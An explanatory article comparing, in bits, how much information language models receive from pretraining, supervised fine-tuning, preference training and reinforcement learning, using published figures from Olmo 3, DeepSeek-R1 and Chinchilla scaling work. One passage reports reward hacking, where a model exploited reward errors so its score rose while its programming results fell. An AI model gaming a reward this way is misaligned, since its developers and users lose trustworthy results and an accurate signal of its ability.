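# How much information language models get from post-training feedback, compared with pretraining

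## Training stages and the ways of measuring information

A language model is a program that reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers train the model to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. In post-training, they adjust the model using example answers, comparisons between answers, and rewards for answers that succeed. These kinds of feedback differ in how much they can teach the model, and researchers usually express the difference in bits.

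When a language model trains on a 10,000-token worked solution to a mathematics problem, it predicts every token, and training compares each prediction with the token that actually follows. This gives 10,000 prediction errors, each tied to a particular place in the text. If the model instead writes a 10,000-token attempt itself and a program checks the final answer, the feedback is a single pass or fail. A fail does not identify the line where the argument went wrong.

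### What goes into each stage

In pretraining, the model processes long stretches of text in batches. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program computes a penalty that grows as the probability of the actual next token shrinks. The program adds up the penalties for the whole batch, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the observed tokens slightly more probable. The weights change once per batch, but every token contributes to the change.

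The result is a base model, which mostly just continues text. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The output names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a list of office-holders might.

Many developers now split pretraining into further stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. After the main pretraining run, the models went through "midtraining" on text rich in code, mathematics and instructions, and then trained on longer documents. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the later stages of the institute's older OLMo 2, lists the ordinary next-token penalty for midtraining too, so midtraining counts as pretraining in terms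 of feedback.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same penalty and changes the text. Each example is a prompt with a chosen answer, and only the tokens of the answer count. For a prompt x and an answer y, the penalty is

−Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)),

a sum over the answer's tokens, each given everything before it. Again the weights change after each batch. A model with this and further post-training, Tülu 3 405B, completes Lambert's line about 2006 with one sentence naming the president and another giving his terms of office.

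Each item of preference training data holds a prompt and two complete answers, with the better one marked. In Lambert's example, both answers explain in a sentence why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering and its effect on short wavelengths, while the other mentions only light and "the atmosphere and stuff". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older procedure, uses such pairs to train a separate reward model that gives any answer a score. The reward model estimates the chance that one answer beats another as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores, so a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance. The language model's own weights change only later, when it writes new answers and the reward model scores them.

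Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model. For each answer, it calculates how much more probable the answer has become than it was under a frozen copy of the starting model, then changes the weights to raise this figure for the better answer relative to the worse one. *WildTrace* (2026), which post-trained Olmo 3 models to study whether training data leaves detectable traces, used batches of 32 pairs. The answers need not come from the model being trained. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from one with 0.6 billion.

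Reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards needs a prompt and a way to check the outcome. The model writes several complete attempts, or rollouts, for each prompt. Olmo 3's checker for mathematics compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. Its checker for code runs a set of tests and returns either the share that pass or, in a stricter version, 1 only if they all do. The training program then subtracts the average reward for the prompt from each rollout's reward to get its advantage, which applies to every token in the rollout. If 2 of 8 rollouts pass, the average is 0.25, so a passing rollout gets an advantage of +0.75 and a failing one gets −0.25. If all 8 pass or all 8 fail, every advantage is zero and the group gives no direction in which to move the weights, so Ettinger and colleagues discard it. The program updates the weights only after the model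 has finished a batch of rollouts and the checker has scored them.

A kind of feedback need not belong to one training stage. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turns next-token prediction into an RL task, in which the model reasons about what comes next and receives a reward if it predicts the token correctly. A sentence from the web then provides right-or-wrong feedback on the model's predictions, whereas ordinary pretraining would reveal the correct token regardless of what the model predicted.

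### Surprisal, entropy and related measures

The measures of information all go back to *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948). The paper treats a message as one selection from a set of possible messages. If all the messages are equally likely, the information in the selection is the logarithm of their number. With base 2 the unit is the bit, so a switch with two positions can hold one bit and a wheel with ten positions can hold about 3.32 bits.

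**Surprisal** is the amount of information in a single event. An event of probability p has a surprisal of −log2 p bits, so heads on a fair coin has 1 bit. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 in 1,000 has 9.97 bits, and one to which it gave 99% has about 0.014. The pretraining penalty on a token equals its surprisal, although training programs usually compute it with natural logarithms, which makes the figure smaller by a factor of 1.44.

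**Entropy** is the average surprisal expected before the outcome is known. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because each side has a surprisal of 1 bit. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens has an entropy of 9.97 bits. If the model instead gives one token a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001, the less likely token still has a surprisal of 9.97 bits, but the entropy is only 0.011 bits because that token rarely appears.

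**Binary entropy** is the same quantity for any event with two outcomes:

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p).

Binary entropy is the average information in a pass/fail verdict when the chance of a pass is p. It is 1 bit at p = 1/2, 0.47 bits at 1/10, and 0.011 bits at 1/1,000, as in the lopsided prediction above. It never exceeds 1 bit, which is where the common claim that RL gives about one bit per rollout comes from. The size of the reward doesn't affect this amount. The rerun of OLMo 2 multiplied the checker's score by ten before training on it, but a verdict of 0 or 10 carries the same information as one of 0 or 1.

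**Mutual information** measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. For example, suppose two trick coins look alike, but one lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone picks one at random and tosses it. Before the toss, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin it is. After the toss, whether it lands heads or tails, one coin has a probability of 90% and the other 10%. That leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the toss has supplied 0.531 bits about the coin. The toss itself had an entropy of 1 bit, since heads and tails were equally likely beforehand, and the other 0.469 bits came from the randomness in how the chosen coin lands.

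**KL divergence** measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and an old one Q, it is the sum, over all outcomes, of P log2(P/Q). Moving from 50:50 to 90:10 gives 0.531 bits, the same as for the trick coins. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) explains why the two match: mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the probabilities after an observation and those before it. The order of the two distributions matters, since moving from 90:10 back to 50:50 gives 0.737 bits. If training raises a token's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 and scales down all the others in proportion, the divergence at that position is 3.98 bits.

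RLHF subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence between the model and a reference copy from the reward, to keep the model close to that copy. Ettinger and colleagues left this penalty out for Olmo 3. With or without the penalty, the divergence measures how much the model's behaviour changed, including changes that are random or make it worse.

### Information offered, stored and relevant to the task

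Arguments about pretraining and RL often use the word "information" for quantities that can differ enormously.

*Information offered* is the most information a feedback signal could give the learner. For a token of text, it is the token's surprisal under the current model. For a pass/fail verdict, it is H(p) on average. In the 10,000-token rollout, only the verdict offers information, because the model produced the tokens itself. The amount also depends on what the model already predicts. Olmo 3's SFT goes through its examples twice, and any answer the model predicts better on the second pass offers fewer bits than on the first.

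By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, this quantity is an upper limit. If training receives information about the world only through the feedback, it cannot add more of that information to the weights than the feedback carried. However, the theorem ignores computing power, and Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this makes it a poor guide to real learners. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from the rules and self-play, without any human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, so on the classical accounts AlphaZero learned almost nothing, yet it plays at a superhuman level. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, "epiplexity", for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Mathematical proofs raise the same difficulty. A proof follows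 from its axioms and would not surprise an unlimited reasoner, but a real model may assign a low probability to every line. Surprisal measured on a real model therefore mixes facts that the model lacked with consequences that it had not worked out.

*Information stored* is the number of bits needed to describe what training changed in the model. The number of weights that changed is a poor measure of it. If a training run could produce only two known models, depending on one coin toss, one bit would be enough to identify the result, even if the two models differed in every weight.

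Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure storage through compression. A model has stored something about a text if the text takes fewer bits to encode with the model than without it. Part of that saving comes from general skill. For example, a model that can do arithmetic will predict the digits of 2^100 without having memorized a page that contains them. To separate memorization from general skill, Morris and colleagues use a reference model that represents the general patterns in the data, and they count only the bits the trained model saves beyond it. If a sentence takes 40 bits with the reference model and 25 with the trained one, the trained model holds 15 bits of what they call unintended memorization. They class the rest of what it has stored about the data as generalization.

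*Task-relevant information* is the part of a signal that helps a model do the intended task well. Suppose a web page gives a plumber's telephone number, which is ten random digits. At 3.32 bits per digit, the number provides about 33 bits to a model that has not seen it before, while a verdict on an algebra problem provides at most 1 bit. But none of the 33 bits are relevant to solving algebra problems, because the number has zero mutual information with how to solve an equation, meaning that knowing it does not reduce the uncertainty about the method.

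The model may well store the number anyway. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contained nothing general to learn, and the models memorized them until they ran out of capacity. Finzi and colleagues put randomly generated passwords for software services in the same class, because they have high entropy but contain almost nothing to learn. Their measure excludes such content, but they add that even structured information may be irrelevant to a given task.

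The one bit in a pass/fail verdict is not automatically relevant. A rollout can reach the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out, and a pass then rewards both mistakes.

### Information about what?

The telephone number shows that a count of bits means little until someone says what the information is about. Lu and colleagues develop this point by considering an agent that learns by acting in an unknown environment. In their simplest case, the environment is a set of coins with unknown biases, and the agent flips one coin at each step and sees how it lands. With eight coins, the agent would need infinitely many bits to know every bias exactly, but at most 3 bits to know which coin lands heads most often.

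An agent that gathers information without regard to its usefulness can spend all its time on useless bits. Lu and colleagues call this the curse of curiosity, and cite an experiment in which a noisy television, an endless source of complex but irrelevant patterns, badly slowed a curious agent's learning. They also cite Ronald Howard's 1966 observation that if losing one's entire savings and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, learning that either happened provides the same amount of information.

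Their solution is to name a *learning target*, written χ, that the agent is supposed to find out. A good target contains a modest number of bits, and an agent that knew it could act with little regret, meaning that its expected reward would fall only slightly short of the best achievable. In the simple case, where the environment determines the target, learning is the fall in uncertainty about it, H(χ) before the experience minus H(χ) after. Anything else the agent picks up does not count. *Gaussian Imagination in Bandit Learning* (2022) clarifies that the target is there to measure what an agent learns, and the agent need not be pursuing it. This matters for language models because their training code does not specify such a target.

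The number of bits that count for a language model can change completely with the target. If the target is the text of the web, all 33 bits of the plumber's number count. If the target is which of two known methods the model should use on a class of problems, it is only one bit, and a few pass-or-fail verdicts may be enough to supply it, much as two heads in a row put the odds on the trick coin at 81 to 1. If the target is the contents of a medical textbook, a short series of such verdicts could not supply them.

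## How many training events each stage contains

A "training event" can mean a scored token, a judgement of a whole output, or an update of the weights. Pretraining contains from less than a hundred times to millions of times as many events as RL, depending on which definition is used.

In the pretraining of the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, each update used a batch of about 8 million tokens, and every token supplied a prediction error. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to a base model. Each R1-Zero update used 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 questions. With a limit of 32,768 tokens per rollout, the batch could contain almost 17 million tokens, about twice as many as the Olmo 3 batch, but it supplied only 512 rewards.

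### Counts from published recipes

Few developers publish enough detail to count the events in every stage. Olmo 3 and DeepSeek's models are among the best documented. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the pretraining of the base model from which DeepSeek later made R1-Zero and its more polished successor, R1. At a much smaller scale, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives a recipe for training models of up to 7 billion weights to plan trips using software tools.

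DeepSeek reports its number of RL updates. The other update counts below are the amount of training data divided by the batch size.

| Model | Stage | What training scored | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Main pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | roughly 1.5 million |
| Olmo 3 32B | Main pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | roughly 700,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Pretraining | 14.8 trillion tokens | – |
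| DeepSeek-R1 | Main SFT stage | 804,745 examples (4.3 billion tokens), two or three times each | 12,600 to 18,900 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Helpfulness reward model | 66,000 preference pairs | about 260 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Safety reward model | 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe | about 410 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL | 5.3 million rollouts | 10,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Second RL stage | about 870,000 rollouts | 1,700 |
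| Trip planner, 7B | SFT | 1,198 examples, four times each | about 150 |
| Trip planner, 7B | RL | 40,000 rollouts on 1,000 tasks | about 160 |

The pretraining figures count all tokens processed, including repeats from documents that the Olmo 3 mix contains more than once. They leave out the later parts of pretraining, which are small by comparison. For the 32B model, Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice in parallel, on 100 billion tokens each, and merged the results. They then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens that included long documents. The largest current models are trained on more text than any in the table. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts their pretraining at tens of trillions of tokens.

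SFT involves far fewer tokens than pretraining. Even three passes through DeepSeek-R1's 4.3 billion tokens of examples come to about 13 billion, less than 0.1% of what its base model saw in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues found in 2023 that only 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well, a result cited in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026).

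The 804,745 SFT examples for DeepSeek-R1 average 5,355 tokens each, because most contain long chains of reasoning. Coding examples average about 7,400 tokens, and general ones, such as writing and factual questions, about 1,400. For about 600,000 of the examples, a version of the model that had already been through RL wrote several answers to each prompt, and DeepSeek kept only correct ones. DeepSeek therefore chose these examples by checking each answer as a whole, and SFT then scored the chosen answers token by token.

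The preference data are smaller still, at 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek had its V3 model compare the two answers in each candidate pair four times, with the answers in random order, and kept the pair only if the average scores differed clearly. It then trained the reward model on each pair once. The roughly 260 updates in the table changed only the reward model, which could then score as many new rollouts as DeepSeek wanted. *DeepSeek-R1* cites this as an advantage of RL over SFT, which needs a complete answer for every prompt. It also names InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, as an early success of SFT followed by RL.

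Developers can generate any number of scores, but training on them helps only up to a point. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's second RL stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting errors in the reward. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model's results on competitive programming problems got worse. At 512 rollouts per update, those 400 updates used about 205,000 rollouts, including some on reasoning tasks that a program could check.

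In the trip-planning recipe, SFT and RL used almost the same number of updates, assuming that the RL batch size of 32 refers to tasks. However, each SFT update used 32 example answers, while each RL update used 256 rollouts (eight per task), so comparing only updates would miss this eightfold difference.

### The count for DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is a useful case because it had no SFT, so RL accounts for all of its post-training. The number of rollouts follows from three published figures:

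10,400 updates × 32 questions × 16 rollouts = 5,324,800 rollouts.

The model wrote 8,192 rollouts at a time. The training program divided them into 16 batches of 512 and updated the model once on each batch before the model wrote more. The run had 650 of these rounds.

The number of different questions used in training is less clear. DeepSeek drew a question 332,800 times during the run and describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 questions. But its list of reasoning prompts for RL has only about 80,000: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. Using that set would have meant more than four passes. The number of rollouts is the same either way.

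DeepSeek-V3's base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens before this run began, or about 2.8 million pretraining tokens for each of the run's 5.3 million RL rollouts. Even this ratio may overstate RL's contribution, because the rollout count includes any groups in which every rollout received the same reward and therefore had zero advantage.

The gap is much smaller if one counts tokens in both stages. DeepSeek limited rollouts to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and to 65,536 for the remaining 2,200. If every rollout had reached the limit, R1-Zero would have generated 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the pretraining total. At an average of 10,000 tokens per rollout, it would have generated 53 billion, or 0.4%. The gap in updates is also modest. Olmo 3 32B had roughly 700,000 updates in its main pretraining run, less than 70 times as many as R1-Zero had in RL.

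### Why a rollout costs more than a token

In pretraining, the text already exists, so the model can predict every token in a passage in parallel, using the actual earlier tokens as context, and the training program can calculate all the prediction errors at once. In RL, the model first has to generate the text one token at a time. A 10,000-token rollout normally takes 10,000 sequential steps before there is an answer to check. After the check, the training program must run the whole rollout through the model again to calculate the weight update.

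DeepSeek's system splits this work into four parts. The first generates the rollouts; the second runs the reward model and a reference copy of the language model; the third applies fixed checks, such as running code against tests; and the last updates the weights. The fixed checks can be slow, so DeepSeek runs them while other parts of the system are working. Unusually long rollouts also cause delays. To finish them sooner, the system predicts several tokens ahead using little compute, and the full model then checks those predictions together.

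DeepSeek reports that the R1-Zero run took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs. That is about 101,000 GPU-hours, or 68 seconds of one GPU's time per rollout. Pretraining the base model on the same type of GPU took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, a single rollout, with one reward at the end, took as much GPU time as pretraining on about 105,000 tokens.

Long rollouts explain only part of this GPU time, since none could exceed 65,536 tokens. Even if every rollout had reached that limit, each RL token would have taken more than two and a half times as much GPU time as a pretraining token. If rollouts had averaged 10,000 tokens, it would have taken about ten times as much. These estimates divide the GPU time for the entire run by the number of tokens, so they include checking, updating the weights and any time the GPUs spent waiting.

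Ettinger and colleagues report that engineering improvements to their training system made RL four times faster than it had been for OLMo 2.

### The growing share of compute

Rollouts take a lot of computing time, so RL can use a substantial share of the total while producing relatively few judgements. That share has grown quickly in the open models that disclose it. All of DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.2%. R1-Zero's RL run, reported a month later, used 3.8% as many GPU-hours as the base model's pretraining. Training R1 and creating its SFT data brought the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5% of the pretraining figure.

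Pretraining Olmo 3 32B took about 1.04 million GPU-hours in total, converted from the days that Ettinger and colleagues report. After releasing the first version of the reasoning model, they continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1. This extension took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 11% of the pretraining total. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) credits a stable RL method and increased post-training compute for bringing its model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.

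These percentages are not strictly comparable because developers count different things. DeepSeek's figure for V3 leaves out earlier research and trial runs, while Ettinger and colleagues include some trials. For SFT, they ran four alternative versions of the same stage, each with a different learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Each run used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 GPU-hours. They also note that testing checkpoints takes a larger share of compute in post-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

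### The length of rollouts

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that training rollouts for the first generation of reasoning models were more than 10,000 tokens long. The essay reports that large commercial laboratories do not usually publish this length, so outsiders have to estimate it from the answers that finished models produce. For example, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000.

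Rollouts may be far longer when a model uses tools for a task such as fixing a large program. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task, counting both what it read and what it wrote. With that allowance, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. The essay's guess is that training on tasks this hard would require at least a million tokens of output per rollout. This is much less certain than the figures for mathematics, because it is based on a test allowance, not on any laboratory's training records. For comparison, the trip-planning recipe limits rollouts to 30,000 tokens and 60 tool uses.

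The longer the rollouts, the fewer rewards a model receives for the same number of tokens. If R1-Zero's rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, it received 5.3 million rewards for the 53 billion tokens it wrote. With rollouts of a million tokens, it would have received only 53,000.

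## Learning from every token: pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Suppose a passage in the training text begins "The sky is", and the next token is "grey". The model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Say the model gives "blue" 50%, "clear" 20%, "grey" 15% and "falling" 5%, and spreads the other 10% over the rest of the vocabulary. The penalty, usually called the loss, is the surprisal of the actual next token, which here is −log2 0.15, or 2.74 bits.

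The training program then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each score. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the gradient is the token's probability minus 1 for the actual token and the token's probability for any other.

| Token | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| clear | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| grey (actual) | 0.15 | −0.85 |
| falling | 0.05 | +0.05 |
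| all others together | 0.10 | +0.10 |

The program works back from the scores to find how much each weight affected them, a procedure called backpropagation. It then changes the weights so that each score moves against its gradient. The score for "grey" rises and the others fall, with "blue" falling the most.

A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, and this one observation yields an error for each of them. Together, these errors contain only 2.74 bits of new information, because the model's probabilities determine them all once the next token is known. If the model had given "grey" a probability of 99%, the gradient for that token would have been −0.01, and the observation would have barely changed the weights.

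### Three bits per token

In an essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, a model at the start of training is given the same opening words and assigns "blue" a probability of 0.001%, as it would if it spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens. The surprisal of "blue" is then 16.6 bits.

Toby Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates the maximum information a model can learn from each token, and how this maximum falls during pretraining. He puts it at about 16 bits at the start, for vocabularies of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. It falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, then to about 3 bits as the model learns to use the context. Ord thinks it stays there for most of training. He notes that a model may learn less than the maximum.

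Ord checks the 3 bits against the size of GPT-4. He assumes that the model has about 10^12 weights, which would take up about 3 × 10^13 bits of storage, and that it trained on about 10^13 tokens. That makes 3 bits of storage per token, just enough to hold all the information in the tokens. Ord is surprised by the close match. He guesses that the model fails to learn some of this information and also uses its weights inefficiently, and that the two shortfalls roughly cancel out.

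The match does not hold for models of known size. At 32 bits per weight, Olmo 3 32B has only 0.19 bits of storage per token of its main pretraining run. A 2024 model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, which Morris and colleagues use as an example, has about 0.02 bits per token.

GPT-4's size is also unconfirmed. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, call the figure of more than a trillion weights a rumour. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates the size of closed models from how many obscure facts they can recall, using 93 open models for calibration. Even this method has a 90% prediction interval of about a factor of three in either direction. If the figure for GPT-4 were off by that much, Ord's ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 9 bits per token.

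### Loss that no model can remove

Three bits is a fair estimate of the loss late in pretraining, but most of that loss comes from unpredictability in the text itself. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives the example "Bob's favorite color is". Even a better model cannot work out the ending, because it depends on Bob. The token still produces a gradient, which pushes the model towards whichever colour the writer named. The essay suggests, as a guess, that this noise is one reason developers use larger batches later in pretraining.

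Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated how much of the loss is of this kind. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, which they call the entropy of natural text. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. They used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula is now called the Chinchilla scaling law.

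The constants should be treated with caution. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the original formula poorly fitted 240 of the data points, which they recovered from a graph by reading the colours of the dots. One of the original team confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The published constants were also rounded too heavily, and Besiroglu and colleagues found more exact values in comments in the original paper's source files.

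For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the original fit gives a loss of 2.77 bits per token and Epoch's refit gives 2.85, both close to Ord's 3. E accounts for 2.44 bits in the original and 2.62 in the refit, or about 90% of each loss. So of every 3 bits a token provides late in pretraining, about 2.7 would remain no matter how large the model was or how much more text it trained on.

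E is an extrapolation, since no one has trained an unlimited model. The two fits' estimates of it differ by 0.18 bits, which is more than the refit's whole data term at 1.4 trillion tokens. E also applies to new text, whereas a model can memorize Bob's favourite colour if the statement about him appears many times in the training data, even though it could never have deduced it.

### How much the weights can hold

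In his check, Ord counts about 30 bits per weight, roughly the disk space a 32-bit number takes up. A model can store and use far less information than that per weight.

Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on random strings and found that they could memorize at most about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra storage held no memorized data.

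Allen-Zhu and Li used facts instead of random strings. They trained models on short biographies of invented people, which gave each person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. Since they chose the details at random from lists of known length, the information in them is easy to calculate. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, for example, so a date contains 16 bits. Each person's details total about 48 bits, not counting the name. Models stored about 2 bits of such knowledge per weight if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. Cutting each weight to 8 bits after training lost none of this knowledge, but cutting it to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per weight.

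The biographies also clearly illustrate irreducible loss. Each of the six sentences came from one of 50 templates, and the sentences could appear in any order. These random choices add about 43 bits to every new biography, nearly as many as the facts themselves. After training on a thousand biographies of the same person, a model can predict her birthday perfectly, but its loss on the next biography will still include those 43 bits.

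The measured capacity also depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to small transformers trained on random labels and found only 0.78 bits per weight. If GPT-4 does have 10^12 weights and trained on 10^13 tokens, its capacity would be 0.36, 0.2 or 0.08 bits per token, depending on which of the three measurements is used, compared with Ord's figure of 3.

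Most of these measurements come from small models and artificial data, but there is some evidence that facts take up space in full-sized models too. Li found that larger open models answer more of his 1,400 factual questions, and that a model's release date makes no detectable difference after controlling for size. Better training methods have made small models much better at reasoning, but apparently have not enabled them to store more facts.

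### An estimate from the loss curve

A model's capacity limits how much information it can store. The loss curve, which tracks the loss during training, offers a way to estimate how much it actually stored.

Suppose a sender transmits a training text to a receiver, and both start with identical untrained models. For each token, the sender transmits just enough bits to identify it given the model's current probabilities, and then both models train on it. At the end, the receiver has the whole text and a trained model. If the receiver had started with the trained model, the text would have taken fewer bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats the difference as the number of bits needed to describe the trained model, and Finzi and colleagues use the same method for a rough estimate of epiplexity.

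On a graph, the difference is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss fell in a straight line from 4 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the area would be half a million bits. For random text, the loss never falls below its starting value, so the area is zero.

The Chinchilla formula gives an approximate answer for a large model. Neither Hoffmann and colleagues nor Besiroglu and colleagues make this calculation; it only uses their constants. For a model of fixed size, E and A/N^α stay the same throughout training, and together they form the floor that the loss would reach with unlimited data. The part above the floor is B/D^β. Adding it up over all the tokens gives B × D^(1−β)/(1−β), and dividing by D gives the average per token:

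B / (D^β × (1−β)).

With Epoch's constants and 1.4 trillion tokens, D^β is about 27,700, so B/D^β is 0.075. Dividing by 0.634 gives 0.119 nats, and multiplying by 1.44 converts this to 0.17 bits.

| | Original fit | Epoch's refit |
|---|---|---|
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Data term at 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.21 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Average area down to the floor | 0.29 bits per token | 0.17 bits per token |
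| Average area down to the final loss | 0.08 bits per token | 0.06 bits per token |

The area under the loss curve down to the floor, roughly 0.2 to 0.3 bits per token, overestimates what the model stored because it includes the gap between the final loss and the floor, which the model has yet to learn. Finzi and colleagues measure only down to the final loss, which in this formula means multiplying the result by β. That gives 0.06 to 0.08 bits per token, or 2% to 3% of the information available from the average token during the run.

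Measurements of how much a model can store also support the smaller figures. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per weight, so learning 0.29 bits per token would mean storing 5.7 bits per weight, more than a model could hold in any of the experiments. Learning 0.06 to 0.08 bits per token would mean storing 1.3 to 1.6 bits per weight, which is within the capacities that Morris and colleagues and Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

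Even 0.06 may be too high. Finzi and colleagues warn that the method is heuristic, and in their experiments it typically gave answers several times larger than a more rigorous method did. If the same is true here, the model stored a few hundredths of a bit per token or less. On the other hand, the calculation uses the loss on new text, so it leaves out anything the model memorized from one passage and could never use elsewhere.

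The formula also adds errors. It describes the final losses of separate training runs, but the calculation treats them as points along a single run. The original experiments used at most 500 billion tokens, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's predictions get worse the further it extrapolates beyond the runs used to fit it. Changing β alone by one standard error would shift the refit's result by a factor of about 1.7, although errors in β and B partly offset each other. The method of counting the weights matters less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main Chinchilla results held up under all three methods it tried.

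The average information per token also falls as training continues. With the same constants, training on ten times as many tokens gives only four to five times as much information in total.

All this lowers Ord's 3 bits per token by a factor of about 40 or 50, but his broader comparison with RL does not need a figure that high. Ord points out that pretraining teaches more per token than RL with million-token rollouts as long as the model learns more than one bit per million tokens. A rate of 0.06 bits per token is 60,000 times that threshold.

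### What a demonstration leaves unmarked

SFT uses the same loss and gradient as pretraining, so each token of an example answer also offers its surprisal. The total is much smaller because there are fewer tokens and a pretrained model already predicts many of them well. If the model gives every token of an answer a probability of 90%, each token offers 0.152 bits, and an answer of 5,355 tokens, the average for DeepSeek-R1's SFT examples, offers about 810 bits. All 4.3 billion tokens in that dataset would offer about 650 million bits, or 82 megabytes, on the first pass. A real model gives some tokens a probability near 100% and others a very low one, so these numbers only indicate the scale.

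The tokens that provide the most bits are not necessarily the ones that make an answer correct. Suppose a problem asks for the speed, in kilometres per hour, of a train that travels 45 kilometres in 30 minutes. An example answer might begin "Great question!", call the speed v, convert 30 minutes to half an hour, and divide 45 by 0.5 to get 90. Only the conversion and the division matter for getting the answer right. But the loss adds up the surprisal of every token, including the greeting and the letter v, so a model could lower its loss by learning the greeting while still dividing 45 by 30.

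More examples help if the irrelevant details vary. A model that sees many greetings but always the same conversion will learn to rely on the conversion. It will also learn how often each greeting occurs, because that lowers the loss too. If every example begins with "Great question!", nothing in the data distinguishes the greeting from the conversion.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that SFT needs more room in the weights than RL because it has to store irrelevant detail along with useful structure. They tested this on grade-school word problems by training only a small number of added parameters in a model that initially solved 76% of them. With 13 parameters, SFT raised this to 83% and RL to 91%. With 120, SFT reached 84% and RL reached 95%.

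The result fits their argument but doesn't isolate the cause, because SFT used answers from another source while RL used the model's own attempts. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on answers the model wrote itself. Some of the difference could come from unfamiliar wording, which takes capacity to learn whether or not the training signal marks the important parts.

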